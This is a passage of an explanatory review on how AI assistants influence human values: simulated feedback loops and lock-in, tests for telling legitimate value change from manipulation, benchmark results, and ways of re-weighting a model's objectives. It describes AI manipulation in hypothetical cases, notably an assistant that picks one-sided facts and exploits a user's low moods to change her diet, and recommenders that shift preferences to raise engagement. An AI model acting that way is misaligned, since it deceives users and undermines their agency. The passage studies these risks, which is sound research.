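The classifier's errors add to the uncertainty, especially for rare cases. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human reader's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation not labelled "severe". If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 4,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about half of the 700 severe cases would be false positives. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.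 Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in how people used them or in who gave ratings.

### When models learn from the people they influence

Small effects on individuals could have larger consequences for society if they feed back into training. A model first learns from people's writing and judgments. People then consult it, and some come to agree with it a little more. Developers collect new writing and comparisons from those people and treat them as independent evidence of what people want, although they partly reflect the earlier model. The next model learns from this evidence, and the cycle repeats. Influence that soon fades in a person can still last in the data if developers record her judgments before it fades. (*ProgressGym*'s Coevolve task simulates part of this loop.)

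The loop does not always magnify a majority. Suppose 52% of people prefer answer A and 48% prefer B, and in each round the model persuades 5% of those who hear the answer they don't prefer to switch. If it always gives A, because A is more popular, support for A reaches 71% after ten rounds. If it gives A 52% of the time and B 48%, equal numbers of people switch in each direction and support stays at 52%. In this example, opinion moves only because the model gives A more often than people prefer it. The details of training therefore matter, because training a model to produce the highest-scoring answer encourages it to give the majority's answer every time.

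### Personal assistants in a changing society

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, simulated a different version of the loop, in which each of 1,000 people has a personal assistant that learns only from her. Each person's values are a position in a space with 60 dimensions, and so is her assistant's picture of those values. A further position represents the values that would serve her best under current social conditions, which the researchers call the environment. The main settings are these:

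- Alignment strength (α) is how strongly the assistant pulls a user towards its picture of her values. Despite the name, it measures influence, not how well the assistant serves her.
- Responsiveness (λ) is how quickly that picture follows changes in her values.
- Social connection is how strongly her neighbours' average pulls on her.
- Learning is how strongly experience pulls her towards the values that suit the environment.
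- Volatility is how fast the environment drifts and how often it suddenly jumps.

At each step, the simulation updates a person's values V and the assistant's picture M. With the default settings for social connection and learning, N as her neighbours' average and E as the environment, the rules are

new V = V + 0.05 × (N − V) + α × (M − V) + 0.05 × (E − V) + a small random change

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

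Suppose that on one dimension, a woman's position is 0.5, her neighbours average 0.6 and the environment has moved to 0.9. Her assistant still estimates her position as 0.3. If we keep α and λ at their default of 0.1 and ignore the random change, one step works as follows.

| Source of change | Calculation | Effect on her position |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.5) | +0.005 |
| Assistant | 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.5) | −0.020 |
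| Environment | 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.5) | +0.020 |
| Total | | +0.005 |

The assistant's pull cancels most of what she learned from experience, so she moves only to 0.505. Without the assistant, she would have moved five times as far. The assistant's estimate of her moves from 0.3 to 0.32. If α were 0.5, she would move backwards, to 0.425.

She has little reason to stop using the assistant, because people in the simulation judge an assistant by how closely it matches their own values. A gap of 0.2 between her position and the assistant's model of her gives an 82% chance that she keeps relying on it, even though that model is 0.6 away from what would serve her best. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the gap from her.

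They also derive a formula for how far a person lags behind a steadily changing environment. With the learning setting at 0.05, the lag is (α + λ) / (0.05 × λ) steps. The table gives this lag for one person and the number of steps she would need, under the update rules, to close half the gap after one sudden change.

| Alignment strength (α) | Responsiveness (λ) | Lag during steady drift | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
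|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

In the simulations, too, strong influence slowed adaptation, particularly when the assistant was also slow to update its picture of the user. Tomašev and colleagues describe the population with α at 0.5 as trapped in outdated values after one extreme change. But under the model's update rules, that population would recover, very slowly, if the environment then stayed still, because the assistant's picture of the user would catch up and the assistant's influence would disappear. In this version of the model, the assistant delays people's adaptation but does not change the values they eventually reach.

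The delay could spread to institutions. In one extension, the environment responds to people's average values, so people who change slowly also slow the change around them. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience, and the assistants have no influence, the environment changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. The speed falls to a third of that level with α at 0.1 and a seventh with α at 0.5. The researchers call this double stagnation.

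Strong social connection can also make groups more alike. If one group's best position is +1, another's is −1, and everyone is closely connected, both groups move towards 0, which suits neither. But the assistants' pull has vanished by the time the population settles, so social influence produces this result even without AI.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user's values no longer fit her environment, the assistant should influence her less and update its picture of her more quickly. In simulations, doing both helped people adapt faster after a sudden change. A real assistant would first need to know how far the user's values were from the ones that would serve her best, and the researchers acknowledge that it could only judge this from indirect signals.

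The conclusion that influence is harmful depends heavily on what the assistant can do. In the main model, it knows only the user's past values and tells her nothing about the world. Real assistants also supply information, which made the AI persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If an assistant with α = 0.1 also doubled how fast its user learned from her environment, her lag would fall from 40 steps to 20, the same as without an assistant. The model also assumes that the environment always moves in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues note that attachment to older values could protect people if society became less willing to defend human rights.

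### One model for everyone

When many people use the same model, they can influence each other through it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. This kind of lock-in affects a whole society, unlike when an assistant holds one user to her initial reward function.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and many users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own noisy observations and also listens to the AI, which learns from all the users. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her earlier view. She therefore counts some of her evidence twice, becomes too confident, and passes that confidence back to the AI.

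The outcome depends on how much trust there is in each direction. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. Lock-in occurs if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users and a trust of 0.12 in both directions, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 1.44. Each round trip from the AI through the users and back multiplies the AI's initial confidence by 1.44, so it is 38 times as large after ten rounds. Real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, more slowly than this confidence grows, so random errors in the early observations become permanent. If trust is 0.08, the product is 0.64 and only about 1% of the original confidence remains after ten rounds, which allows new evidence to correct the early errors.

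Having millions of users makes the threshold easier to cross, but how much easier depends on how the AI weighs them. If it gave all its users together the weight of one person, the product would equal each user's trust in the AI, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The theorem shows that the final estimate will be wrong, but not by how much, so a society could lock in an estimate that is almost right. Applying the theorem to values also requires assuming that questions of value have a correct answer and that people are gathering evidence about it.

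To study beliefs expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with the language model GPT-4.1-nano. They held views on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, including whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, they consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read and summarised everyone's views. Another topic was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had harmed her legacy by not retiring. Opinions on this started in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds.

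The result shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the simulation's design made agreement likely. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave it a reputation for expertise. The same language model also played everyone, and Gong and colleagues found that simulated survey respondents agree with each other far more than real people do. Real people could also weigh the authority's summary against their friends' views, rival sources and their own experience.

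Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages and found that it dropped suddenly and stayed lower after the release of some GPT versions trained on more recent human data. They describe this as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

The timing fits the hypothesis, but there are other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users or be good at a few popular tasks, which would narrow what people ask about without changing what they believe. Messages to a chatbot are also a poor measure of values, because most people who ask for help with code or an essay don't reveal any. In some cases, diversity increased over time, perhaps because users found more things to do with the models. A clearer test would track the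 same people's values over time and compare those who switched to the new version with similar people who didn't.

### From simulations to real societies

The simulations support conditional claims. If assistants pull people towards their past values and nothing offsets that pull, people will adapt more slowly. If enough people trust a model that trusts them in return, errors can become permanent. But neither study estimated its key settings from real people. A step in the norms simulation also has no fixed length, so a lag of 40 steps could mean 40 days or 40 years. The experiments on individuals can't fill this gap yet, because they measured the effects of one or a few conversations and the simulations require the effects of years of use.

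The norms simulation also uses the same people throughout. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore applies only to change within a generation, although much of the past change in public opinion came from younger generations replacing older ones. People who grow up with AI assistants could be affected more than the participants in current experiments, or they could learn to distrust the assistants.

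There are several reasons to expect weaker effects than in the simulations. Influence from other people often wears off, and Teng and colleagues cite research in which conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than about three days. They suggest that AI persuasion may last longer because a chatbot can tailor its arguments, but their own two-week result is too uncertain to show this. Qiu and colleagues add that people check facts and that AI systems can gain abilities from sources other than human judgments, both of which could weaken the loop.

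Recommender systems are a useful precedent. Researchers have studied for years whether these systems trap people in echo chambers by repeatedly showing them content they agree with. Some randomised experiments have found such effects, and other studies have found the opposite. Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion. A plausible feedback loop therefore does not guarantee a large effect on society, even when billions of people use the technology.

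Users can also pull assistants away from the values developers want them to express. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this with three language models in simulated ten-turn conversations. They steered the assistant towards one value, such as security, while another model played a user who favoured the opposite, such as self-direction. Steering that looked successful early on often faded or reversed after a few turns. These results concern assistants' behaviour rather than changes in human values, but they suggest that an assistant steered towards a value may not keep promoting it.

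Opposing influences can also cancel each other out. If two equally persuasive systems argue for opposite sides of a policy, average opinion may barely move, even if each conversation changes the person's view a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about contests in which one side has the more capable system. Competition between assistants may not help much if they all lean the same way. When Liscio and colleagues left their three models unsteered, all three favoured self-direction over security and concern for others over power, though the second preference was weak in two of them.

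## Separating legitimate value change from manipulation

Persuasion experiments show that an AI system can change people's moral judgments, but we can't tell from a changed rating whether a person learned something or was tricked. Suppose Joan eats meat most days, sees nothing wrong with it, and uses an AI assistant to plan her meals. After six months, she thinks eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and has given it up.

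Two histories fit these facts. In the first, Joan asks how farms raise the chickens she buys. The assistant answers accurately, explains how defenders of these farms reply to their critics, and leaves the conclusion to her. In the second, training on user ratings has taught the assistant that people who cook without meat rate its recipes more highly. It brings up slaughterhouses on evenings when Joan has said she feels low, and it never mentions farms that treat animals well. A developer who had only a record of the recipes Joan chose could not tell which history had occurred.

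More data of that kind would not help, because identical reward numbers can describe both manipulation and help, as the cases of Bob and Diana from Carroll and colleagues showed. Knowing whether eating meat is wrong would not be enough either, because someone sure that it is wrong can still object to how the second assistant changed Joan's mind.

An assistant has good reason to act on Joan's new values only if the change in them was legitimate. Manipulation is influence that serves the influencer's goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. Researchers disagree about what makes a change legitimate. Carroll and colleagues, who cite Ammann (2024) on this problem, note that many objectives are designed to avoid influence altogether because it is hard to specify which influence is acceptable. Researchers have proposed comparing a change with what would have happened anyway, examining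 the process behind it, and asking whether the person endorses it.

### Estimating what would have happened without the AI

Once Joan has used an AI assistant, nobody can observe how her preferences would have evolved without it, so a developer has to estimate this inaction baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for developers to do so before releasing a new recommender.

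Their method represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives x·u, the item's value to her. The chance that she picks an item is proportional to e^(β × x·u), where β measures how consistently she chooses. With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by β.

A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from the items she has seen and chosen so far. Training adjusts the network until the choices implied by its estimates match those users made. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it offer items to a simulated user, use the network to predict her choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat. They estimate the baseline the same way, using random recommendations to approximate having no recommender.

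The distance between the two forecasts is the extra value that the user's new preferences give to the items she picked:

distance = Σ (x·u_new − x·u_baseline)

If Joan now values a lentil recipe at 8, and would have valued it at 3 without the assistant, each lentil recipe she picks adds 5 to the distance. But the distance covers only the recipes she picks, so it can miss a change in her preferences. If she has always liked lentils and the assistant has turned her against beef, she will pick lentils and value them as much as ever, and the distance will be zero.

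Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders to avoid such shifts. The penalised systems maximised the sum of three scores, which rated the same choices by the user's current, initial and baseline preferences. The users were simulated, because researchers can't check estimates against a real person's hidden preferences. These simulated users tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected the system to offer. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting others towards those preferences. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users. A myopic system optimises only for the next choice, while a long-horizon system plans ahead.

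| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Baseline preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement, with items that users would originally have considered worthless. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as slight, though a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The penalised system's high sum is weak evidence on its own, because the system learned to maximise it. The paper's plots are more informative, and they show that the preferences of that system's users stayed closer to the baseline.

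These systems trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them using the true rules by which preferences changed. A developer would have only the neural network's estimates. When the researchers used the network for both training and scoring, it estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised long-horizon system, more than double the true 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised system, close to the true 15.52. A developer relying on these estimates would still have chosen the better system, but would have greatly overrated the worse one. Because the researchers designed the simulated users so that shifting their preferences would benefit the recommender, the experiment doesn't show how often real recommenders have that incentive.

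### Removing the incentive to change people

Ordinary engagement still makes up a third of the penalised objective, so the penalty outweighs the incentive to shift preferences but doesn't remove it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove this incentive in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it. They give a person's political beliefs as one example.

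An action can affect reward by several causal routes. When Joan's assistant suggests a lentil recipe, she may rate it highly because it is quick and cheap. The suggestion may also help turn her against meat, which raises her ratings of later vegetarian recipes. A path-specific objective counts the first effect and excludes the second. During training, the developer calculates how Joan would have rated each recipe if her values had developed under some default behaviour, so the assistant gets no reward for turning her against meat.

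In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective learns from rewards calculated as if the person were still blocking the short route. Trying that route then achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route. Similarly, an assistant could adapt to Joan's new diet without ever having had a reason to cause the change. However, the agent is indifferent to where the person stands, so it also has no reason to keep him out of the river.

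Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten topics, in which users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. They tried three defaults: simulating a random recommender, assuming a simple rule for how preferences evolve, and holding preferences at their starting point. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

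Preferences still drifted, because accurate recommendations repeatedly showed people the same topics. Even a random recommender caused some drift. This is a problem for Carroll and colleagues' baseline too, since random recommendations also influence preferences.

Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, though a single bad outcome can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A system designed only to interest him would radicalise him even without an incentive to.

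The calculation also depends on a good model of the user. Over more than one step, experiments alone cannot isolate an action's effect along one causal route, so developers must make further assumptions or work in a simulation. The method suits cases where the developer can say in advance which part of the person is delicate. It is awkward for Joan's assistant because her views on meat affect what counts as a good recipe.

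### Problems with using a baseline

An experiment could randomly give the assistant to some people and not others. Suppose that 30% of those with the assistant turn against meat within six months, compared with 20% of those without it. The assistant raised the share by ten percentage points. But if Joan is among the 30%, the chance that she changed because of the assistant could be anywhere from one third to 100%. It is one third if the assistant never prevented anyone from changing, and 100% if it stopped the 20% who would have changed without it and converted a different 30%. More participants would not narrow this range, because nobody appears in both groups.

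The comparison becomes harder to interpret as assistants spread, because AI systems still influence people without one through their friends, newspapers and advertisements. The experiment would then measure the effect of Joan's own assistant when many other people also have one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the baseline to limit an AI system's influence on preferences. They measure the gap between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a reference policy, and they cap both the gap at each step and its total over time. The reference policy can vary with the setting, so a developer might compare a teaching system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching.

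Their cap at each step is meant to limit how fast a person changes, but the formula limits the gap between her and the baseline. Suppose Joan's opposition to meat is measured from 0 to 1, and the gap is capped at 0.10 per step and 0.60 in total. If the gap grows by 0.02 a month, it reaches 0.12 in the sixth month and exceeds the cap per step. If the assistant instead moves her by 0.09 in the first month and holds her there, the gaps over six months total 0.54, which is within both caps. The gap also compares expected preferences, so an assistant equally likely to push a user in either direction could have a large effect on her without widening the gap.

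A more basic objection is that the baseline may be bad. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Joan's original view of meat came partly from advertising and her parents' cooking, and neither gives it special authority. Treating every departure from that view as suspect would favor those earlier influences over later ones.

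The baseline also doesn't distinguish Joan's two histories. In both, she ends up equally far from where she would otherwise have been, so a limit strict enough to stop the manipulative assistant would also stop the informative one. Good teaching often changes people a lot, so a large departure from the baseline is only a reason to look at how the assistant produced it.

### Whether the change came through reasons

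One way to judge how a person's values changed is to require that the change come through reasons the person could inspect, question and reject. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes reconsidering what is important from drifting because of outside pressure or manipulation.

Preference data can't show whether a change in values was legitimate or manipulated, because a ranking doesn't record the reasons behind it. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Lists of written principles can also misrepresent people's values, because participants may contribute slogans instead of what they care about, or accept a model's suggestion that the developer then records as the participant's own value.

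Edelman and colleagues favour thick models of value, which represent why people hold a value, how it relates to their other values and which situations it applies to. Such models restrict what can count as a value, roughly as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without settling which values people should have. They can also represent some changes as improvements, such as when a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one or resolves a conflict between two others. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact could adopt the broader value of respecting her listener, which explains when each should come first.

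Suppose that Joan used to judge a dinner by whether her family enjoyed it and now also considers how the animals lived. That looks like correcting an omission, but she could sincerely give the same explanation whether the assistant had helped her legitimately or manipulated her. A process test therefore needs to cover what the assistant did and why, as well as Joan's eventual reasons. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and they list how to distinguish moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

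Factual accuracy is easier to check. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This rule would forbid an assistant from inventing a statistic about slaughterhouses, but they do not apply it to moral disagreements.

It would not rule out an assistant that chose its facts to steer Joan. Suppose there are ten true and independent considerations about eating meat. Five each double the odds that it is wrong, and the other five each halve them. If Joan starts at even odds and hears all ten, she should end at even odds. If the assistant tells her only the first five, and she takes them for a fair sample, her odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. Everything she heard was true and none of her factual beliefs became less accurate, but the assistant's choice of facts determined her conclusion.

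Every answer leaves something out, so a process test can't require the assistant to mention everything, but it can require that the assistant's influence hold up once the person knows how it was produced. If Joan learned that the assistant had given her only one side, and that its training rewarded it for turning people away from meat, she would have reason to discount what it told her. In the first history, she could learn everything about the assistant's methods and still find its answer useful.

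An auditor can also check for selective argument by asking an assistant the same question from two accounts, one belonging to a committed meat-eater and the other to someone considering giving up meat. The answers can acceptably differ in tone and detail, but if each account gets only the considerations against its owner's starting view, the assistant is choosing arguments for their effect. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues would fail this test because it chose which side to argue based on the participant's first rating.

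Requiring all change to come through reasons would also be too strict. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form preferences by acting, and that after a choice they often value the chosen option more than before. Joan might cook lentils for months because they are cheap, come to like them, and only then start to think about animals. Her taste changed without any argument, which seems harmless if she chose the recipes herself, but less so if the assistant quietly stopped offering meat. For such changes, the process test has to cover whether she could see what the assistant was doing and refuse it.

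### Whether the person endorses the change

Joan's own verdict depends on when she gives it. At the start she might have agreed to let the assistant challenge her views on food, and that consent would count in the assistant's favour. But she might also have said no if asked whether she wanted to become someone who refuses meat. Treating that answer as decisive would let her earlier self block any change of mind she did not already want.

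Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement instead judges the whole course of events by the person's preferences at the end of the period. It requires that she would not then strongly prefer a readily available alternative. Joan would approve of her new diet in both histories, just as Bob approves of conspiracy theories after his conversion. Successful manipulation can cause a person to endorse it, so later approval is poor evidence of legitimate change when the AI could have shaped the preferences behind that approval.

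A study by Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a step from one value to another. According to Edelman and colleagues, who include Klingefjord, a language model interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should respond in difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. The interviewer tried to find out what each participant would pay attention to in choosing a good response, rather than whether they were for or against abortion. Some people who at first wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible came to focus on whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience.

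Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another in a particular situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a moral graph, in which the values are points and arrows lead from one value to another that a participant judged wiser. An algorithm uses the arrows to identify the values that participants collectively consider wisest for the situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

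This shows that people on different sides of a divisive issue can accept such a procedure, but not that the winning values are wiser or that anyone's values changed legitimately. Majority judgments can also form a cycle, in which most people see a gain in wisdom from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. A cycle has no clear winner, and the result may depend on the algorithm.

In Joan's case, a panel could judge whether considering both the animals and her family's enjoyment is wiser than considering only her family's enjoyment. It would give the same answer for both histories, because both involve the same change. Unlike preference data, the moral graph includes a judgment about the content of a change, but it contains no information about how a particular person came to make that change.

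Several checks make it harder for manipulation to produce its own endorsement, though none rules it out. The person can judge the change after learning how the influence worked, and again after some weeks without the assistant, when any pressure from it may have faded. Pettigrew's test for nudges requires approval both before and after the nudge, so the later self doesn't decide alone. People who never used the assistant can also judge the change. But a thorough manipulator could prepare the person for learning how the influence worked, and a panel of outside judges offers little independence if its members have spent years with the same model.

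Kanwal and Tran require a system to pass the endorsement test and stay within their limits on influence and factual error. This would stop some manipulation that endorsement alone would allow, but it also means that any one test can wrongly block a legitimate change. The informative assistant moved Joan as far as the manipulative one did, so a limit on influence could rule out the informative assistant even if she endorsed the change and learned only true things.

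Another of their conditions limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Joan's new concern for animals may conflict for years with her love of her mother's beef stew. An assistant could reduce that conflict by talking her out of the concern.

### Testing assistants for value manipulation

Existing tests of AI assistants are much narrower. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, which they define as people's capacity to shape their own future through action. One of the six is avoiding value manipulation.

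In those tests, a simulated user states a very unusual value and faces a decision where it conflicts with an ordinary benefit. For example, she cares a great deal about palindromes and has to give up money for them. The assistant does well if it accepts her value and helps her act on it, and badly if it steers her towards the money. The researchers chose odd values because more familiar moral ones could trigger a model's safety rules and confound the results. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate queries for each behaviour, and the researchers selected 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, graded the answers by deducting points from ten.

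The table compares the results with those for deferring important decisions. In that test, a user asks the assistant to make a major life decision for her, and a good answer leaves it to her.

| Developer | Avoids value manipulation | Defers important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 56.2% | 30.3% |
| xAI | 52.0% | 17.8% |
| Anthropic | 25.1% | 59.5% |
| Average of all 25 models | 42.1% | 39.2% |

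Anthropic's models supported agency most across the six behaviours, but they did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that models overall scored relatively well on this behaviour because supporting agency here largely coincides with following instructions. This overlap limits what the scores mean, because a sycophantic assistant that agreed with everything would do well, while one that openly reminded the user of the downsides of her choice might lose points for steering her. Under a process test, that reminder is legitimate influence because it is open and she can reject it.

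Human ratings give the grading some support. Across all six behaviours, 468 people assessed 900 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's scores agreed with their average at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. But each test is a single exchange in English with a simulated user, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a target and recommend testing longer interactions.

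A test closer to Joan's case would follow users for months and measure their values before, during and after. Researchers would withhold the assistant from a random group of them, compare what it told people with opposite starting views, and ask users for their verdict again once they knew how the assistant had been trying to influence them. HumanAgencyBench includes none of these steps, so a good score on it is not evidence that an assistant would treat Joan fairly.

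### Choosing between the tests

The tests require different information and produce different errors, so a developer has to decide which errors matter most. An assistant for schoolchildren has to be able to change their minds, so a strict baseline is a poor fit because it can flag legitimate learning as manipulation. For a companion chatbot whose company earns more when users become attached to it, missing a case of manipulation may be the greater danger.

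| Test | Information needed | Manipulation it can miss | Legitimate change it can reject | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How similar people develop without the AI | Influence that leaves the average unchanged or keeps a bad baseline in place | Teaching that moves people a long way | Researchers who can withhold the AI from some users at random |
| Process | What the AI told the person, what it left out and what its training rewarded | One-sided selection, if nobody checks for omissions | Change through experience or habit | Auditors, with the developer's help |
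| Endorsement beforehand | The person's earlier wishes | Influence she agreed to without understanding it | A change her earlier self would have refused | The user |
| Endorsement afterwards | The person's later wishes | Influence that also changed her standards | A change she resents now but may value later | The user |
| Moral graph | Many people's judgments of a step between values | A widely approved change produced by bad means | A new value that few people understand yet | Anyone who can recruit a suitable panel |

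One reasonable approach is to use the baseline to find large effects, then examine the process that produced them, with the user's informed verdict as further evidence. The developer holds much of the information this requires and may profit from the influence. Outsiders can still run the two-account check without access to private conversations, because they can write both users' histories themselves.

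## Re-balancing the objectives of a deployed model

After accepting that a shift is real and legitimate, a developer still has to change the model's behaviour to reflect it. An assistant has several objectives, such as being helpful and protecting privacy, and a shift often changes how much people care about one relative to another. Re-balancing means changing the weights on those objectives, the written rules that settle conflicts between them, or the data the model learns from.

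### How weights choose between answers

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to tell her team that a colleague will be away. Answer A explains his absence in full, including a diagnosis she once mentioned. Answer B says only that he will be away. A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on privacy, while B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If helpfulness has weight w and privacy has the rest, the totals are

A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

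B: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w)

A scores higher than B when w is above two thirds. At a weight of 70%, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.66. At 65%, A scores 0.655 and B scores 0.67. This five-point change reverses the choice, although cutting the weight from 100% to 70% would not. The size of a change in weights is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. To predict that, a developer has to check how many real requests lie close to their tipping points.

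In a trained model the reversal is less abrupt, because RLHF penalises moving away from the starting model. If the starting model was equally likely to answer A or B, ideal training makes the odds of A equal to e^(gap/τ), where the gap is A's total minus B's and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.05, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 70% to 65% cuts the chance of A from 65% to 43%. With τ at 0.01, the same change cuts it from 95% to 18%.

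A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise. Answer C, which says that the colleague is unwell but not what is wrong with him, scores 0.74 on helpfulness and 0.48 on privacy. A beats C when helpfulness has more than 64% of the weight, and B beats C when it has less than 70%, so C never wins under any weighting. A developer who wants C can instead set a floor, for example by choosing the most helpful answer that scores at least 0.4 on privacy. Weights suit objectives that people are willing to trade against each other, but a protection that should hold however much helpfulness is lost is better set as a floor.

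### Changing the weights without full retraining

A developer who builds fixed weights for the objectives into the reward has to retrain the model whenever those weights change. She can avoid this by conditioning the model on the weights. During training, she picks weights at random for each prompt, includes them in it, and uses them to score the model's answer. After release, she can rebalance the objectives by changing the weights in the prompt. This works only for the objectives and the range of weights that training covered, and anyone who controls the prompt can change the balance.

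Another approach trains one model for each objective and combines them later. The DPO derivation showed that, for an ideally trained model, an answer's reward equals τ log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. If both models had the same starting point and the same τ, it follows that the best model for a weighted reward has

odds of A = (odds under the helpfulness model)^w × (odds under the privacy model)^(1 − w)

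Suppose the helpfulness model gives odds of 4 to 1 for A over B, and the privacy model gives odds of 1 to 9. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(4 × 1/9), or 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance of A. With 75% of the weight on helpfulness, the chance rises to 62%.

Combining predictions like this means running both models for every answer. Averaging their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. This only approximates the combined predictions, because a model's log-odds are not a linear function of its parameters. It works best when fine-tuning has moved both models only a short way from a shared starting point. Neither method helps if people begin to care about something for which no model exists, such as whether an assistant encourages them to depend on it.

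Giving a model ordinary instructions is the cheapest way to try to re-balance its objectives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put questions from the World Values Survey to 106 language models and converted the answers into scores on ten values. They then tried to change the scores of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. A targeted prompt raised Qwen's score for power from 0.44 to the intended 0.85 and changed its other scores little. Prompts meant to raise the score for tradition had almost no effect.

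Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to predict the least demanding intervention that would work for each value, from a prompt up to a new round of pre-training. On a second dataset, its predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so a developer who always tried a prompt first would have done better. The paper's text lists power as a value that a prompt can change in Qwen, but a table lists it as needing training. Survey answers are also only a proxy for behavior, since a model's answers can change without a matching change in how it acts in a long task.

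### What new preference data can change

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that collecting new comparisons and training on them is enough to update a model. It studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then measured what the next stage, preference training, added.

Their test has 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of a sample. The drift in a stance is the change in its average probability between the start and end of a training stage.

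Supervised fine-tuning moved stances early. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral responses by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Each shift matched the most common stance in the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in stance was a side effect.

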